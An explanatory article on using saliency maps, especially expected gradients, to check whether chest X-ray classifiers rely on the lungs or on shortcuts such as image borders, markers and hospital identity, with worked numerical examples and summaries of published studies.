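# Using saliency maps and expected gradients to check whether a chest X-ray model relies on the lungs or on the image borders

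## Why a chest X-ray model may rely on something other than the lungs

A saliency map, or attribution map, scores each pixel of an image by its importance to a model's output. In chest radiography, auditors use these maps to check whether a model that detects disease relies on the lungs or on something else in the radiograph, such as a letter in the corner, the position of the patient's shoulders or the image border. One method for computing the map, expected gradients, compares the radiograph with many other images and averages the results.

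These audits check whether a model relies on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no medical connection to the disease. A model that relies on a shortcut can score well at the hospitals that supplied its training data and fail elsewhere, so high accuracy at those hospitals does not rule out the problem.

### From pixels to a probability

A computer stores a radiograph as a grid of brightness values. Research models commonly shrink it to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves 50,176 numbers. A neural network passes these through many layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions to produce one number, z, for each finding, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. This number is the log odds that the finding is present. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it into a probability, so log odds of −2, 0 and 2 give 12%, 50% and 88%. A threshold turns the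 score into a yes or a no. For instance, in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on 14 findings. They tuned a threshold for each finding on films from the training hospital and flagged the finding whenever its log odds exceeded that threshold.

Auditors have good reason to explain the log odds rather than the probability, because the probability hardly changes near 0% and 100%. An increase in log odds from 4 to 6 is as large as one from 0 to 2, but it raises the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

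Many saliency methods build on the gradient, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. The gradient has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the log odds change when that pixel alone gets slightly brighter. If an entry is 0.3, making the pixel 0.01 brighter raises the log odds by about 0.003. One backward pass through the network gives all 50,176 entries, so gradients are quick to compute. But they only describe small changes, so a pixel inside a metal letter can have a gradient close to zero even though erasing the whole letter would change the diagnosis.

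### What a chest film shows besides the lungs

Radiographers put a laterality marker, usually a metal L or R, in the field of view to distinguish the patient's left from right. Many machines also write text into the pixels, such as a hospital code or a note that the scanner was portable. Collimation, which narrows the X-ray beam with metal shutters, can leave a blank frame whose width depends on the operator and the machine. The image also shows the shoulders and collarbones at the top, the diaphragm at the bottom, and the heart's outline across much of the middle. Their positions depend on posture and on how deeply the patient has breathed in.

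A model may also rely on medical equipment visible in the X-ray. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, list breathing tubes, chest drains and pacemakers among the objects that can stand in for a diagnosis. The best-documented case is the chest drain, which doctors insert to treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier pneumothorax network with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with a drain and 0.770 on those without. (The AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The network therefore did better on patients whose collapsed lung a doctor had already found. The gap was smaller for MedCLIP, a model trained on images and reports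 together, for which Pedersen and colleagues measured 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without.

A less visible cue is the projection, the direction in which the beam crosses the chest. For a postero-anterior (PA) film, the patient stands facing the detector and the beam enters from the back. For an antero-posterior (AP) film, the beam enters from the front, often with the patient in bed, and the heart looks larger because it lies further from the detector. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* that staff take AP films when the patient is too ill to stand or is in isolation. In their training data, 83% of the COVID-positive films were AP, against 65% of the negative ones, and their best network raised more false alarms on AP films than on PA films. The share of AP films also varies between hospitals.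 In the collections that Chapagai and colleagues used, it was 38% at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 84% among the Stanford films with a recorded view, and zero in Hanoi.

The word "edge" has two meanings in this literature. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, use "image edges" for the margins of the picture. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, use "edge density" for the amount of sharp contrast in a region. Here, "image border" means the outer frame of the radiograph, including its corners and any markers there, and "intensity edge" means a sharp change of brightness anywhere in the image, such as the outline of a rib. A metal letter in the corner lies on the image border and has many intensity edges, so a map that highlights it may reflect either.

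### How pooling hospitals creates a shortcut

Suppose every film with pneumonia comes from hospital A, whose radiographers use a round metal token, and every film without pneumonia comes from hospital B, which uses a plain letter. The token predicts the label perfectly. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on these films, and relying on the token reduces them at least as well as relying on any shadow in the lung. The token is probably also easier to detect, because it looks much the same every time. DeGrave and colleagues observed that many early COVID-19 detectors had training data of this kind, with positive and negative films from separate sources.

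A model may learn to rely on something other than the lungs even if the disease is only somewhat more common at one hospital than at another. The classic demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The team knew of no earlier work that had tested whether such models perform well at outside hospitals. They gathered 158,323 frontal radiographs: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a standard convolutional network on NIH films, on Mount Sinai films and on both together, and used the Indiana films only for testing.

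The network trained on both hospitals looked far better than the others, with an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the two hospitals combined. In Indiana, its AUC was 0.815. On Mount Sinai films alone it was 0.805, and on NIH films alone 0.733, about the same as networks trained at a single hospital achieved on their own patients (0.802 and 0.750). Within either hospital, then, it distinguished patients with pneumonia from those without it no better than the single-hospital networks did, and its higher combined AUC came from ranking one hospital's patients above the other's.

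A model can score well on films pooled from two hospitals by recognizing only which hospital each film came from. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the films had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Part of the difference comes from labelling, since at Mount Sinai a radiologist's mention of possible pneumonia counted as positive. About 91% of the positive films come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negative ones from the NIH. A model that ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film gives only two scores, so its AUC is the average of those two shares, roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this ranking on their test films, higher than either single-hospital network achieved on its own hospital's patients.

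They then tested the explanation directly by drawing five training cohorts that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from either hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC on new films from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
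| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training cohort, the better the network performed on new X-rays from the same hospitals. On X-rays from Indiana, however, the networks trained on unbalanced cohorts all did worse than the one trained on the balanced cohort. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap between performance at the training hospitals and at Indiana was statistically significant for all four unbalanced cohorts and absent for the balanced one.

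A network can use the hospital as a cue only if it can recognise which hospital a film came from, and this proved easy. A separate network trained only to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH films, 99.98% of Mount Sinai films and 95.6% of Indiana films. Another distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency department films without error. The researchers found out why only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the emergency films were archived with black and white inverted.

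The study's heatmaps come from the network that identified hospitals, not the one that detected pneumonia. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH films into 49 cells and computed how strongly each cell indicated the NIH. On average, 36 of the 49 cells were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The corners contributed most. In the heatmaps of individual films, the brightest spot was often the metal laterality token, but the researchers had subtracted the average from these heatmaps, which hides the many weaker regions. The heatmaps therefore show that the token reveals the hospital. The experiment with the five cohorts shows that the pneumonia network used the hospital's identity, but it cannot show which pixels carried that information.

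### Clues that are not at the border

Clues to a film's origin also appear away from the image border, so an auditor cannot remove them all by cropping. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 films from each of four public collections, blanked out everything except the heart, the lungs and the large vessels beside them, and trained a network to name the collection. It was right 98.96% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from the shape of the cut-outs, since line drawings of the organs alone still gave about 89% accuracy. Differences in projection cannot explain such results, because Rafferty and Rajan used only PA films and their network also named the source almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.993 out of 1.

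In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) blanked out a rectangle covering the lungs in Spanish radiographs and trained networks on the rest of the image. These networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. Birth year, sex and projection alone gave 0.72 and 0.60, so the remaining pixels contained useful information beyond those three facts. More relevant to an audit, networks trained on complete radiographs did better on images without the lungs than on images showing only the lungs. These results show that a network can score well with little information from the lungs. They are not all evidence of relying on shortcuts, because fluid can show outside the lung outline and an isolated lung is unfamiliar to a network trained on complete radiographs.

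Pedersen and colleagues distinguish localised shortcuts, such as a drain, from diffuse ones, such as the noise pattern of a particular scanner. In their Spanish data, films from one manufacturer's machines also had an "R" in the corner, so they could not tell which kind of shortcut mattered. A saliency map can highlight a letter, but it has no particular place to highlight when noise is spread across the film. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also describes cues that people cannot see, such as traces of sex and race in brain scans. A shortcut may also be a real disease. *RoentMod* (2025), which presents a tool for adding a finding to an existing radiograph, warns that a model can use one finding as a stand-in for another that often occurs with it.

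Cropping can also fail in practice. Harkness and colleagues retrained their best network on films cropped to the lung region, and the retrained network raised more false alarms on AP films than the version trained on full films.

### The families of saliency method

The oldest approach for neural networks is to display the gradient. Each pixel's brightness in the map shows the size of its gradient entry, so the map has the same resolution as the input, but it often looks like scattered noise.

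Class activation maps (CAM) use the output of the network's last convolutional layer, a coarse grid on which each channel records where a learned pattern occurs. CAM multiplies each channel by its weight in the final score and adds up the results. Grad-CAM replaces those weights with averaged gradients, so it also works on networks without the special final layer that CAM requires. Both methods produce smooth, readable heatmaps, but at low resolution. On a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-pixel film, so a marker can blur into the shoulder beside it. Zech and colleagues drew their heatmaps with a variant of CAM.

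Occlusion is a test that needs no gradients. The auditor covers one patch of the X-ray at a time, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. But the cover adds a new object to the image, which can also affect the model. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi painted a plain grey square over corner text, the part of the network they were studying gave the corner more weight than before.

LIME hides random combinations of small regions, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model to those outputs. The fitted weights become the map. SHAP also alters regions, but it divides the change in output among them using a game-theory rule for sharing a joint reward fairly. Both methods are still used, and Chapagai and colleagues ran them alongside Grad-CAM.

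Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network to the pixels, using fixed rules at each layer to divide it among that layer's inputs. Wang and colleagues point out that one common version is the same, apart from a scaling factor, as multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient.

Path methods add up gradients along a path from a reference image to the radiograph, instead of taking the gradient at the radiograph alone. This helps when the model's output has levelled off, because the gradient at the radiograph would then be close to zero. Integrated gradients uses one reference image and a straight path, while expected gradients averages over many reference images.

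### Three meanings of "attends to"

People looking at a heatmap tend to say that the model "attends to" the marker. This can mean three things, each of which needs separate evidence: the map is bright there, those pixels change the output, or the model depends on the marker in a way that would affect its performance at another hospital.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi found that a model component can highlight the corner of a film but have little effect on the diagnosis. They studied vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and use components called attention heads to set how much weight each patch receives. In 62% of 200 COVID-19 films, one head gave the top-left corner more than twice as much attention as the centre of the picture. Filling in the corner text with surrounding texture lowered the corner's attention in 158 of the 200 films, so the text did attract this head. Switching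 the head off in a network for diagnosing chest films changed the predicted label in 4.9% of the films with the corner pattern and 5.2% of the others. Switching off three such heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. That may be right, but the fill-in test measured attention and not the diagnosis, so the results are equally consistent with a network that makes little use of the text.

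The features a model would need at another hospital depend on that hospital. A metal token that distinguishes Mount Sinai's X-rays from the NIH's doesn't help in Indiana, but a chest drain goes with a collapsed lung almost everywhere, so a model that relies on drains may pass its tests at many new hospitals. Zech and colleagues warned that such a model might miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, because patients who arrive with one don't have a drain yet.

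## How an expected gradients map is computed

A plain gradient map can miss a feature that has already had its full effect on the output, a problem called saturation. Path methods such as integrated gradients and expected gradients avoid it.

### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate saturation with a model that has a single input:

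f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

In a model with one input, x, let the output equal x until x reaches 1 and stay at 1 for larger x. At x = 2, a small change in x doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input, as some methods do, still gives 0. But the output is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, and the whole difference must be due to x.

A metal marker on a chest X-ray could appear dark on a gradient map for the same reason, if the network's output stops rising once the marker is bright enough to recognise.

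Large networks do saturate. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in the online journal Distill, tracks the output of the photo classifier Inception V4 as a black image gradually turns into a photograph. The output for the correct class rises early and nearly flattens before the photograph is complete. Most of the large gradients occur while the image is still nearly black, so a gradient map of the finished photograph does not show them.

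### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, measures the gradient all the way along. The auditor picks a reference image x′, which most papers call a baseline, and blends it step by step into the radiograph x. The attribution of pixel i is

IG_i(x, x′) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here f is the model's output, which for a chest radiograph should be the log odds. The number α is the radiograph's share of the blended image, so the image is the reference at α = 0, one quarter radiograph at α = 0.25, and the radiograph itself at α = 1. The fraction after the integral sign is pixel i's gradient in the blended image, and the integral averages that gradient over the whole path. The factor in front, x_i − x′_i, is the pixel's change in brightness from the reference to the radiograph. A pixel's attribution is therefore its change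 in brightness times its average gradient along the path.

In the one-input example with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from x = 0 to x = 2 and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in x, which is 2, gives an attribution of 1, equal to the rise in the output.

The integrated gradients of all the pixels sum to f(x) − f(x′), the total change in the model's output. This property is called completeness. When α increases by a tiny amount dα, pixel i changes by (x_i − x′_i) dα, and the output changes by the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient times its change. Adding up these changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives f(x) − f(x′), and pixel i's part of that total is its integrated gradient.

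A pixel can also get an attribution of zero from this formula if it has the same brightness in the radiograph and the reference, if the output doesn't respond to it anywhere on the path, or if its effect is positive on one stretch of the path and negative on another and the two cancel. The first case is one reason the choice of reference matters. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of cancellation with the function a + b − ab. With zeros as the reference and b = 2, the gradient for a falls steadily from 1 to −1 along the path, so a gets an attribution of 0 whatever its value.

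A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly without special methods, so it averages the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the path. In the one-input example with m = 5, the gradients at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying it by the path's length of 2 gives an attribution of 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points, the attribution is 0.96.

### From one reference image to many

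Expected gradients comes from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. (Janizek and Lee, two of its authors, later wrote the COVID-19 shortcut study with DeGrave.) They replaced the single reference image with a reference distribution D, such as the training set, and defined a pixel's attribution as the average of its integrated gradients over all the references in D:

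EG_i(x) = average of IG_i(x, x′) over references x′ from D

Computing this directly is slow because it requires evaluating gradients along a full path for every reference. In *XU-RS* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, one calculation with 128 references took 73,216 gradient evaluations, using 512 points on the path for 123 of the references and 2,048 for the other five.

Erion and colleagues avoided this by rewriting the formula. An integral over α from 0 to 1 is the same as an average over values of α drawn uniformly from that range. The factor x_i − x′_i does not depend on α, so it can move inside the average. Expected gradients is then an average over references of an average over α, and the two merge into one:

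EG_i(x) = E [ (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i ], with x′ drawn from D and α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

E stands for the expected value, the average over all possible draws, and it gives the method its name. In this form there is no need to finish one path before starting the next. Every gradient evaluation can use a new reference and a new point on its path:

1. Draw a reference image x′ at random from the reference distribution.
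2. Draw a number α at random between 0 and 1, and blend the two images into x′ + α(x − x′).
3. Run the model on the blended image and compute the gradient of the log odds for every pixel.
4. Multiply each pixel's gradient by x_i − x′_i, the difference between its brightness in the radiograph and in the reference.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 k times and average the results pixel by pixel.

Each draw takes one backward pass, so a map with k = 200 requires 200 passes. The blended image looks like a double exposure, with two faint sets of ribs and perhaps two markers. No radiograph in the training data looks like that, but the method assumes that the model's gradients are still informative for such images.

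The result is a signed number for each pixel. Positive values raise the log odds relative to the references and negative ones lower them. Both signs can occur within one lesion. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the rims of the lesions had positive attributions and their interiors negative ones. Published maps often hide the sign. For its pictures, the Distill article summed each pixel's attributions over the colour channels, took the absolute value and capped the result at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels would not dominate. Auditors who want to do arithmetic with a map need the signed values from before this processing.

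### A two-pixel example

Suppose a radiograph has only two pixels, a lung pixel L and a border pixel B, and the model's output is their product, f = L × B. The radiograph has (L, B) = (0.8, 0.5), so the output is 0.4. The reference distribution contains two images, (0, 0) and (0.4, 0.5), with equal probability.

With the black reference, (0, 0), the blended image is (0.8α, 0.5α). Because f is the product of L and B, the gradient for L is B, which equals 0.5α and averages 0.25 over the path. Multiplying this average by the change in L, 0.8, gives L an attribution of 0.2. The gradient for B is L, which equals 0.8α and averages 0.4. Multiplying by the change in B, 0.5, gives B an attribution of 0.2 as well. The two attributions sum to 0.4, which is the output for the radiograph minus the output for the black image.

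With the reference (0.4, 0.5), B stays at 0.5 along the whole path, so its attribution is 0. The gradient for L is 0.5 throughout and L changes by 0.4, so L's attribution is 0.2. This again equals the whole change in output, from 0.2 to 0.4.

Averaged over the two references, the attributions are 0.2 for the lung pixel and 0.1 for the border pixel, which sum to 0.3. Completeness requires this sum to equal the model's output for the X-ray minus its average output for the references, which is 0.4 − (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3.

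The sampling algorithm approaches these values gradually. Four draws might look like this:

| Reference | α | Blended image (L, B) | Gradient (L, B) | Result for L | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.3 | (0.24, 0.15) | (0.15, 0.24) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| (0.4, 0.5) | 0.9 | (0.76, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.76) | 0.20 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.8 | (0.64, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.64) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| (0.4, 0.5) | 0.1 | (0.44, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.44) | 0.20 | 0 |
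| Average | | | | 0.21 | 0.11 |

In this model, neither pixel has any effect alone, because the output is zero whenever either pixel is zero. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) argues that an attribution method should divide such a joint effect only among the features that take part in it. Expected gradients does so here, but the map doesn't show that the effect was joint. A model that added 0.25 × L and 0.2 × B would have an output of 0.3 for this radiograph and, with the black image as its only reference, the same attributions of 0.2 and 0.1.

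### What the axioms promise

Nobody knows the correct map for a real network, so Sundararajan and colleagues started from axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have. Integrated gradients satisfies all the axioms described here, and so does expected gradients, because it is an average of integrated gradients.

For expected gradients, completeness means that the attributions sum to the model's output for the radiograph minus its average output for the references. If a radiograph has log odds of 1.5 for pneumonia and the references average −1, the map divides 2.5 units of log odds among the pixels. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that this property gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. It also lets auditors sum the attributions over a region, such as the image border, to get that region's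 contribution in log odds. Sundararajan and colleagues summed attributions by group for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score, and all other pairs together contributed −3%.

Sensitivity has two parts. The first requires that if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails this requirement in the saturation example. Completeness guarantees that it is met for a single reference. If a radiograph and its reference differ only in the marker, every pixel outside the marker gets exactly zero, and the attributions of the marker's pixels add up to the entire change in log odds.

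The second part, which some papers call "dummy", requires that a feature get zero if the output never depends on it. Erion and colleagues use the word "sensitivity" for this part alone. The requirement holds even for a map from a single draw, because the gradient of an ignored pixel is zero in every blended image. If a network ignored the image border, its expected gradients map would therefore be blank there, with no sampling noise. A non-zero value at the border shows that the output depends on those pixels in at least one blended image, but that image may not resemble any real film.

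Implementation invariance promises the same map for any two networks that give the same output for every possible image, however differently their layers are arranged. The plain gradient has this property too, but layer-wise relevance propagation does not, and neither does DeepLIFT, a related method that passes differences from a reference back through the layers. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks:

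max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The two networks' formulas always give the same result. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with zeros as the reference, integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ for both networks. Each of the other two methods gives the two networks different attributions. An auditor comparing the maps of two chest X-ray models would want any difference to come from what the models compute, not from how their layers are arranged.

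Expected gradients also satisfies the linearity axiom, so if a hospital averages the log odds of five networks, the ensemble's map is the average of the five networks' maps, provided they all use the same references. Wang and colleagues caution that a method can satisfy axioms like these without producing a useful explanation.

### How many samples are enough

For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) settled on 128 steps for AlexNet, an early photo classifier, after comparing its maps with maps that used 300. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 steps for three language models and 1,000 for a fourth. The number of steps a model needs depends on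 how sharply its gradient changes along the path.

Expected gradients needs more samples than integrated gradients because each sample changes the reference as well as the point on the path. The Distill article used 500 samples for all its comparisons and reported that, with the same number of samples, expected gradients was further from completeness than integrated gradients. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many.

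In the two-pixel example, the border pixel's true attribution is 0.1, but single draws range from 0 to 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.13. With 5 draws, the standard error is 0.058, more than half the true attribution. It falls to 0.009 with 200 draws and 0.006 with 500. These figures are only an illustration, because a real network takes thousands of pixels as input and has a much less regular gradient.

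Erion and colleagues tested convergence on artificial data with 60 features by comparing attributions computed from 1,000 reference samples with those from fewer. The values settled by 100 to 200 samples, and the team used 200 in its benchmarks. A chest X-ray has more than 800 times as many inputs, so this result isn't a safe guide to how many samples it needs. The team also reports that one sample is enough when expected gradients are used during training to penalise unwanted attributions. The errors then average out over many thousands of training steps, whereas a map of a single X-ray averages only the samples drawn for it.

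A common check on convergence is the completeness gap. The auditor adds up the attributions, compares the sum with the model's output for the radiograph minus its average output for the references, and takes more samples if the two differ by much. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check for integrated gradients. It takes little compute and catches large errors, but it tests only the total. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for integrated gradients, the gap equals the numerical error in the sum over all pixels. Errors in individual pixels can cancel within that sum.

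A single draw can produce such a case in the two-pixel example. If the algorithm draws the black reference and α = 0.375, each pixel gets 0.15. The sum is exactly 0.3, so the gap is zero, but the border pixel's attribution is 50% too high and the lung pixel's is 25% too low.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how large these hidden errors are in real networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, so a straight path between two images divides into segments, and the gradient is constant within each one. Their algorithm finds every segment, takes one gradient in each and weights it by the segment's length, which gives the exact integrated gradients. They applied it to three networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with a black reference. The usual approximation, with enough steps for the attributions to sum to approximately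 the right total, differed from the exact attributions by an average of 24%, 25% and 45% on the three networks.

Using more steps did improve accuracy. The three networks needed on average 137, 150 and 269 steps to get consistently within 5% of the exact values, after Sotoudeh and Thakur excluded images that needed more than 1,000. With the trapezoidal rule, which gives the two end points of the path half weight, the averages fell to 92, 92 and 223. They also found cases where 5 steps gave an accurate result by luck, while 4 or 6 gave a poor one. The same happens in the one-input example, where the trapezoidal rule with five intervals gives exactly 1 because the kink in the function lies halfway between two of the points.

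*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) tries to place the sampling points better. It treats each pixel as a separate integral with its own error. It uses about 1% of the validation images to estimate how fast the gradients change along the path, then uses that estimate to choose the sampling points for the rest. *IDGI* (2023) argues that each step also adds noise that is not numerical error, so a map may remain grainy after its values have settled.

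The auditor should therefore check the pixels or regions of interest as well as the total. They can compute the map twice with different random seeds and compare the results, or report standard errors. In *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, a paper on bank loss forecasts, Mei and Lin (2026) recommend reporting standard errors for expected gradients alongside the completeness gap and fixed seeds. To get the standard error of the border's total contribution, the auditor adds up the border's pixel values within each draw, takes the standard deviation of these sums across draws and divides it by the square root of the number of draws. Combining the errors of single pixels as if they were independent would be wrong, because all the pixels in a draw share one reference and one value of α.

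### How expected gradients performed in benchmarks

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients, plain gradients and random scores on 18 benchmarks. Each benchmark hides features in an order based on a method's attributions and measures how the model's output or accuracy changes. The benchmarks cover every combination of three choices: whether to keep or remove the top features; whether to rank features by positive, negative or absolute attribution; and whether to replace a hidden feature with its mean, a value from another sample, or an estimate based on the remaining features.

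Expected gradients came first in 17 of the 18 benchmarks. The exception was one of the benchmarks that keep the features with the largest absolute attributions, where integrated gradients scored 0.920 and expected gradients 0.919. Most of the margins were small. In one typical benchmark, expected gradients scored 3.731, integrated gradients 3.667, plain gradients 0.096 and random scores 0.033. Both path methods therefore outperformed plain gradients by far more than they differed from each other.

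The paper reports that so many wins would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.00007). That calculation treats the 18 benchmarks as independent coin tosses, but they all score attributions on the same data and overlap heavily in design. Filling hidden features with their mean or with values from other samples may also favour expected gradients, because that method also compares the input with other samples.

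The data were synthetic and contained no images. Each sample had 60 random numbers, some in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99, and the label was a linear function of them. The team used 900 samples for training and 100 for testing. On a second data set without the correlated groups, expected gradients had the best or joint best score on all 18 benchmarks. Neighbouring pixels in a radiograph are also strongly correlated, so the first data set resembles chest films in this respect, but the benchmarks did not test whether a map can distinguish a marker from a lung.

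### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, an older way of cleaning up gradient maps, adds random noise to the image many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results. It turns out to be closely related to expected gradients. Suppose the reference distribution consists of noisy copies of the radiograph itself, x′ = x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise. The blended image is then x + (1 − α)ε, a copy with less noise, and the difference x − x′ is −ε. (The formula in the Distill article leaves out the minus sign.) Expected gradients becomes the average of

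−ε × ∂f(x + (1 − α)ε)/∂x

The version of SmoothGrad that multiplies gradients by the input averages

(x + ε) × ∂f(x + ε)/∂x

SmoothGrad multiplies the gradient by the noisy image instead of the noise alone, and always takes the gradient at the full noise level instead of at a random level between zero and full.

According to a conjecture in the article, SmoothGrad's maps look smooth because the added noise spreads attribution across neighbouring pixels. In a real image, a pixel's neighbours nearly determine its brightness, so a network can rely on one pixel of a group and ignore the rest. Independent noise in each pixel breaks this link, and the network's attribution may then spread over the whole group. A smoother map is not necessarily more accurate. SmoothGrad also doesn't solve saturation unless the noise is large. In the one-input example at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of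 0.1 leaves x above 1 in practically every noisy copy, so the gradient is still 0.

### The SHAP library's gradient explainer

Most auditors will compute expected gradients with existing software, such as GradientExplainer in the SHAP library for Python. The user supplies a model and a set of background images, which serve as the references. By default, GradientExplainer uses 200 samples per map. It can also return the variance of each pixel's attribution, which an auditor can use to judge the sampling noise.

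Captum, a library for the PyTorch framework, has a similar function called GradientShap, which uses 5 samples by default. In the two-pixel example, the standard error with 5 samples was more than half the border pixel's attribution. Captum can also report the completeness gap. Some descriptions of the method, such as the one in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), include adding Gaussian noise to the input. Both libraries offer this step but leave it off by default, so their default settings compute plain expected gradients.

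SHAP is named after Shapley values, the game-theory rule for sharing a joint reward. Applying the rule to an image means switching the pixels one at a time from their reference values to their values in the radiograph, and recording how much the model's output changes at each switch. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in output when that pixel is switched, taken over every possible order of switching. There are far too many orders to try them all, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that even one order takes 10,000 runs of the model for a 100 by 100 image. Expected gradients changes all the pixels together along a straight line, which is much faster but a different calculation.

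Expected gradients and Shapley values agree in some cases, and they agree exactly for the product L × B. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) compared the gradient method with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values without gradients, on an industrial model whose inputs were a few single numbers and a particle-size distribution with 20 entries. Over 72 pairs of input and reference, the two methods' results for the single numbers had a correlation above 0.99.

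Shapley values and integrated gradients can also differ sharply. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a reference of zeros, Shapley values attribute half of the output to each input. Integrated gradients attributes all of it to the input with value 1, because the output equals that input at every point on the straight path from the reference. If the larger input were a marker and the smaller one a shadow in the lung, the map would show nothing at the marker, even though setting the marker to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

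## How the choice of reference images changes the map

An expected gradients map explains the model's output relative to the references, so changing the references changes what the map explains, even if the radiograph and the model stay the same. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) relates this to research on how people explain events to each other. People usually answer the question "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is something that could have happened but didn't. For an expected gradients map, P is the model's output for the radiograph and Q is its output for the references.

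### A model that relies on a dark border

Suppose again that a radiograph has only a lung pixel L and a border pixel B, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The model's log odds for the disease are

f = 3L − 5B

A brighter lung raises the log odds, which is reasonable because pneumonia looks white on an X-ray. A darker border also raises them, which is a shortcut. The radiograph being audited has L = 0.6 and B = 0, so its log odds are 1.8, a probability of 86%.

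The model is linear, so the gradients are 3 and −5 in every blended image. A pixel's attribution is therefore its gradient times the difference between its brightness in the radiograph and its average brightness in the references.

| References | Average (L, B) | Lung | Border | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One black image | (0, 0) | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| One white image | (1, 1) | −1.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
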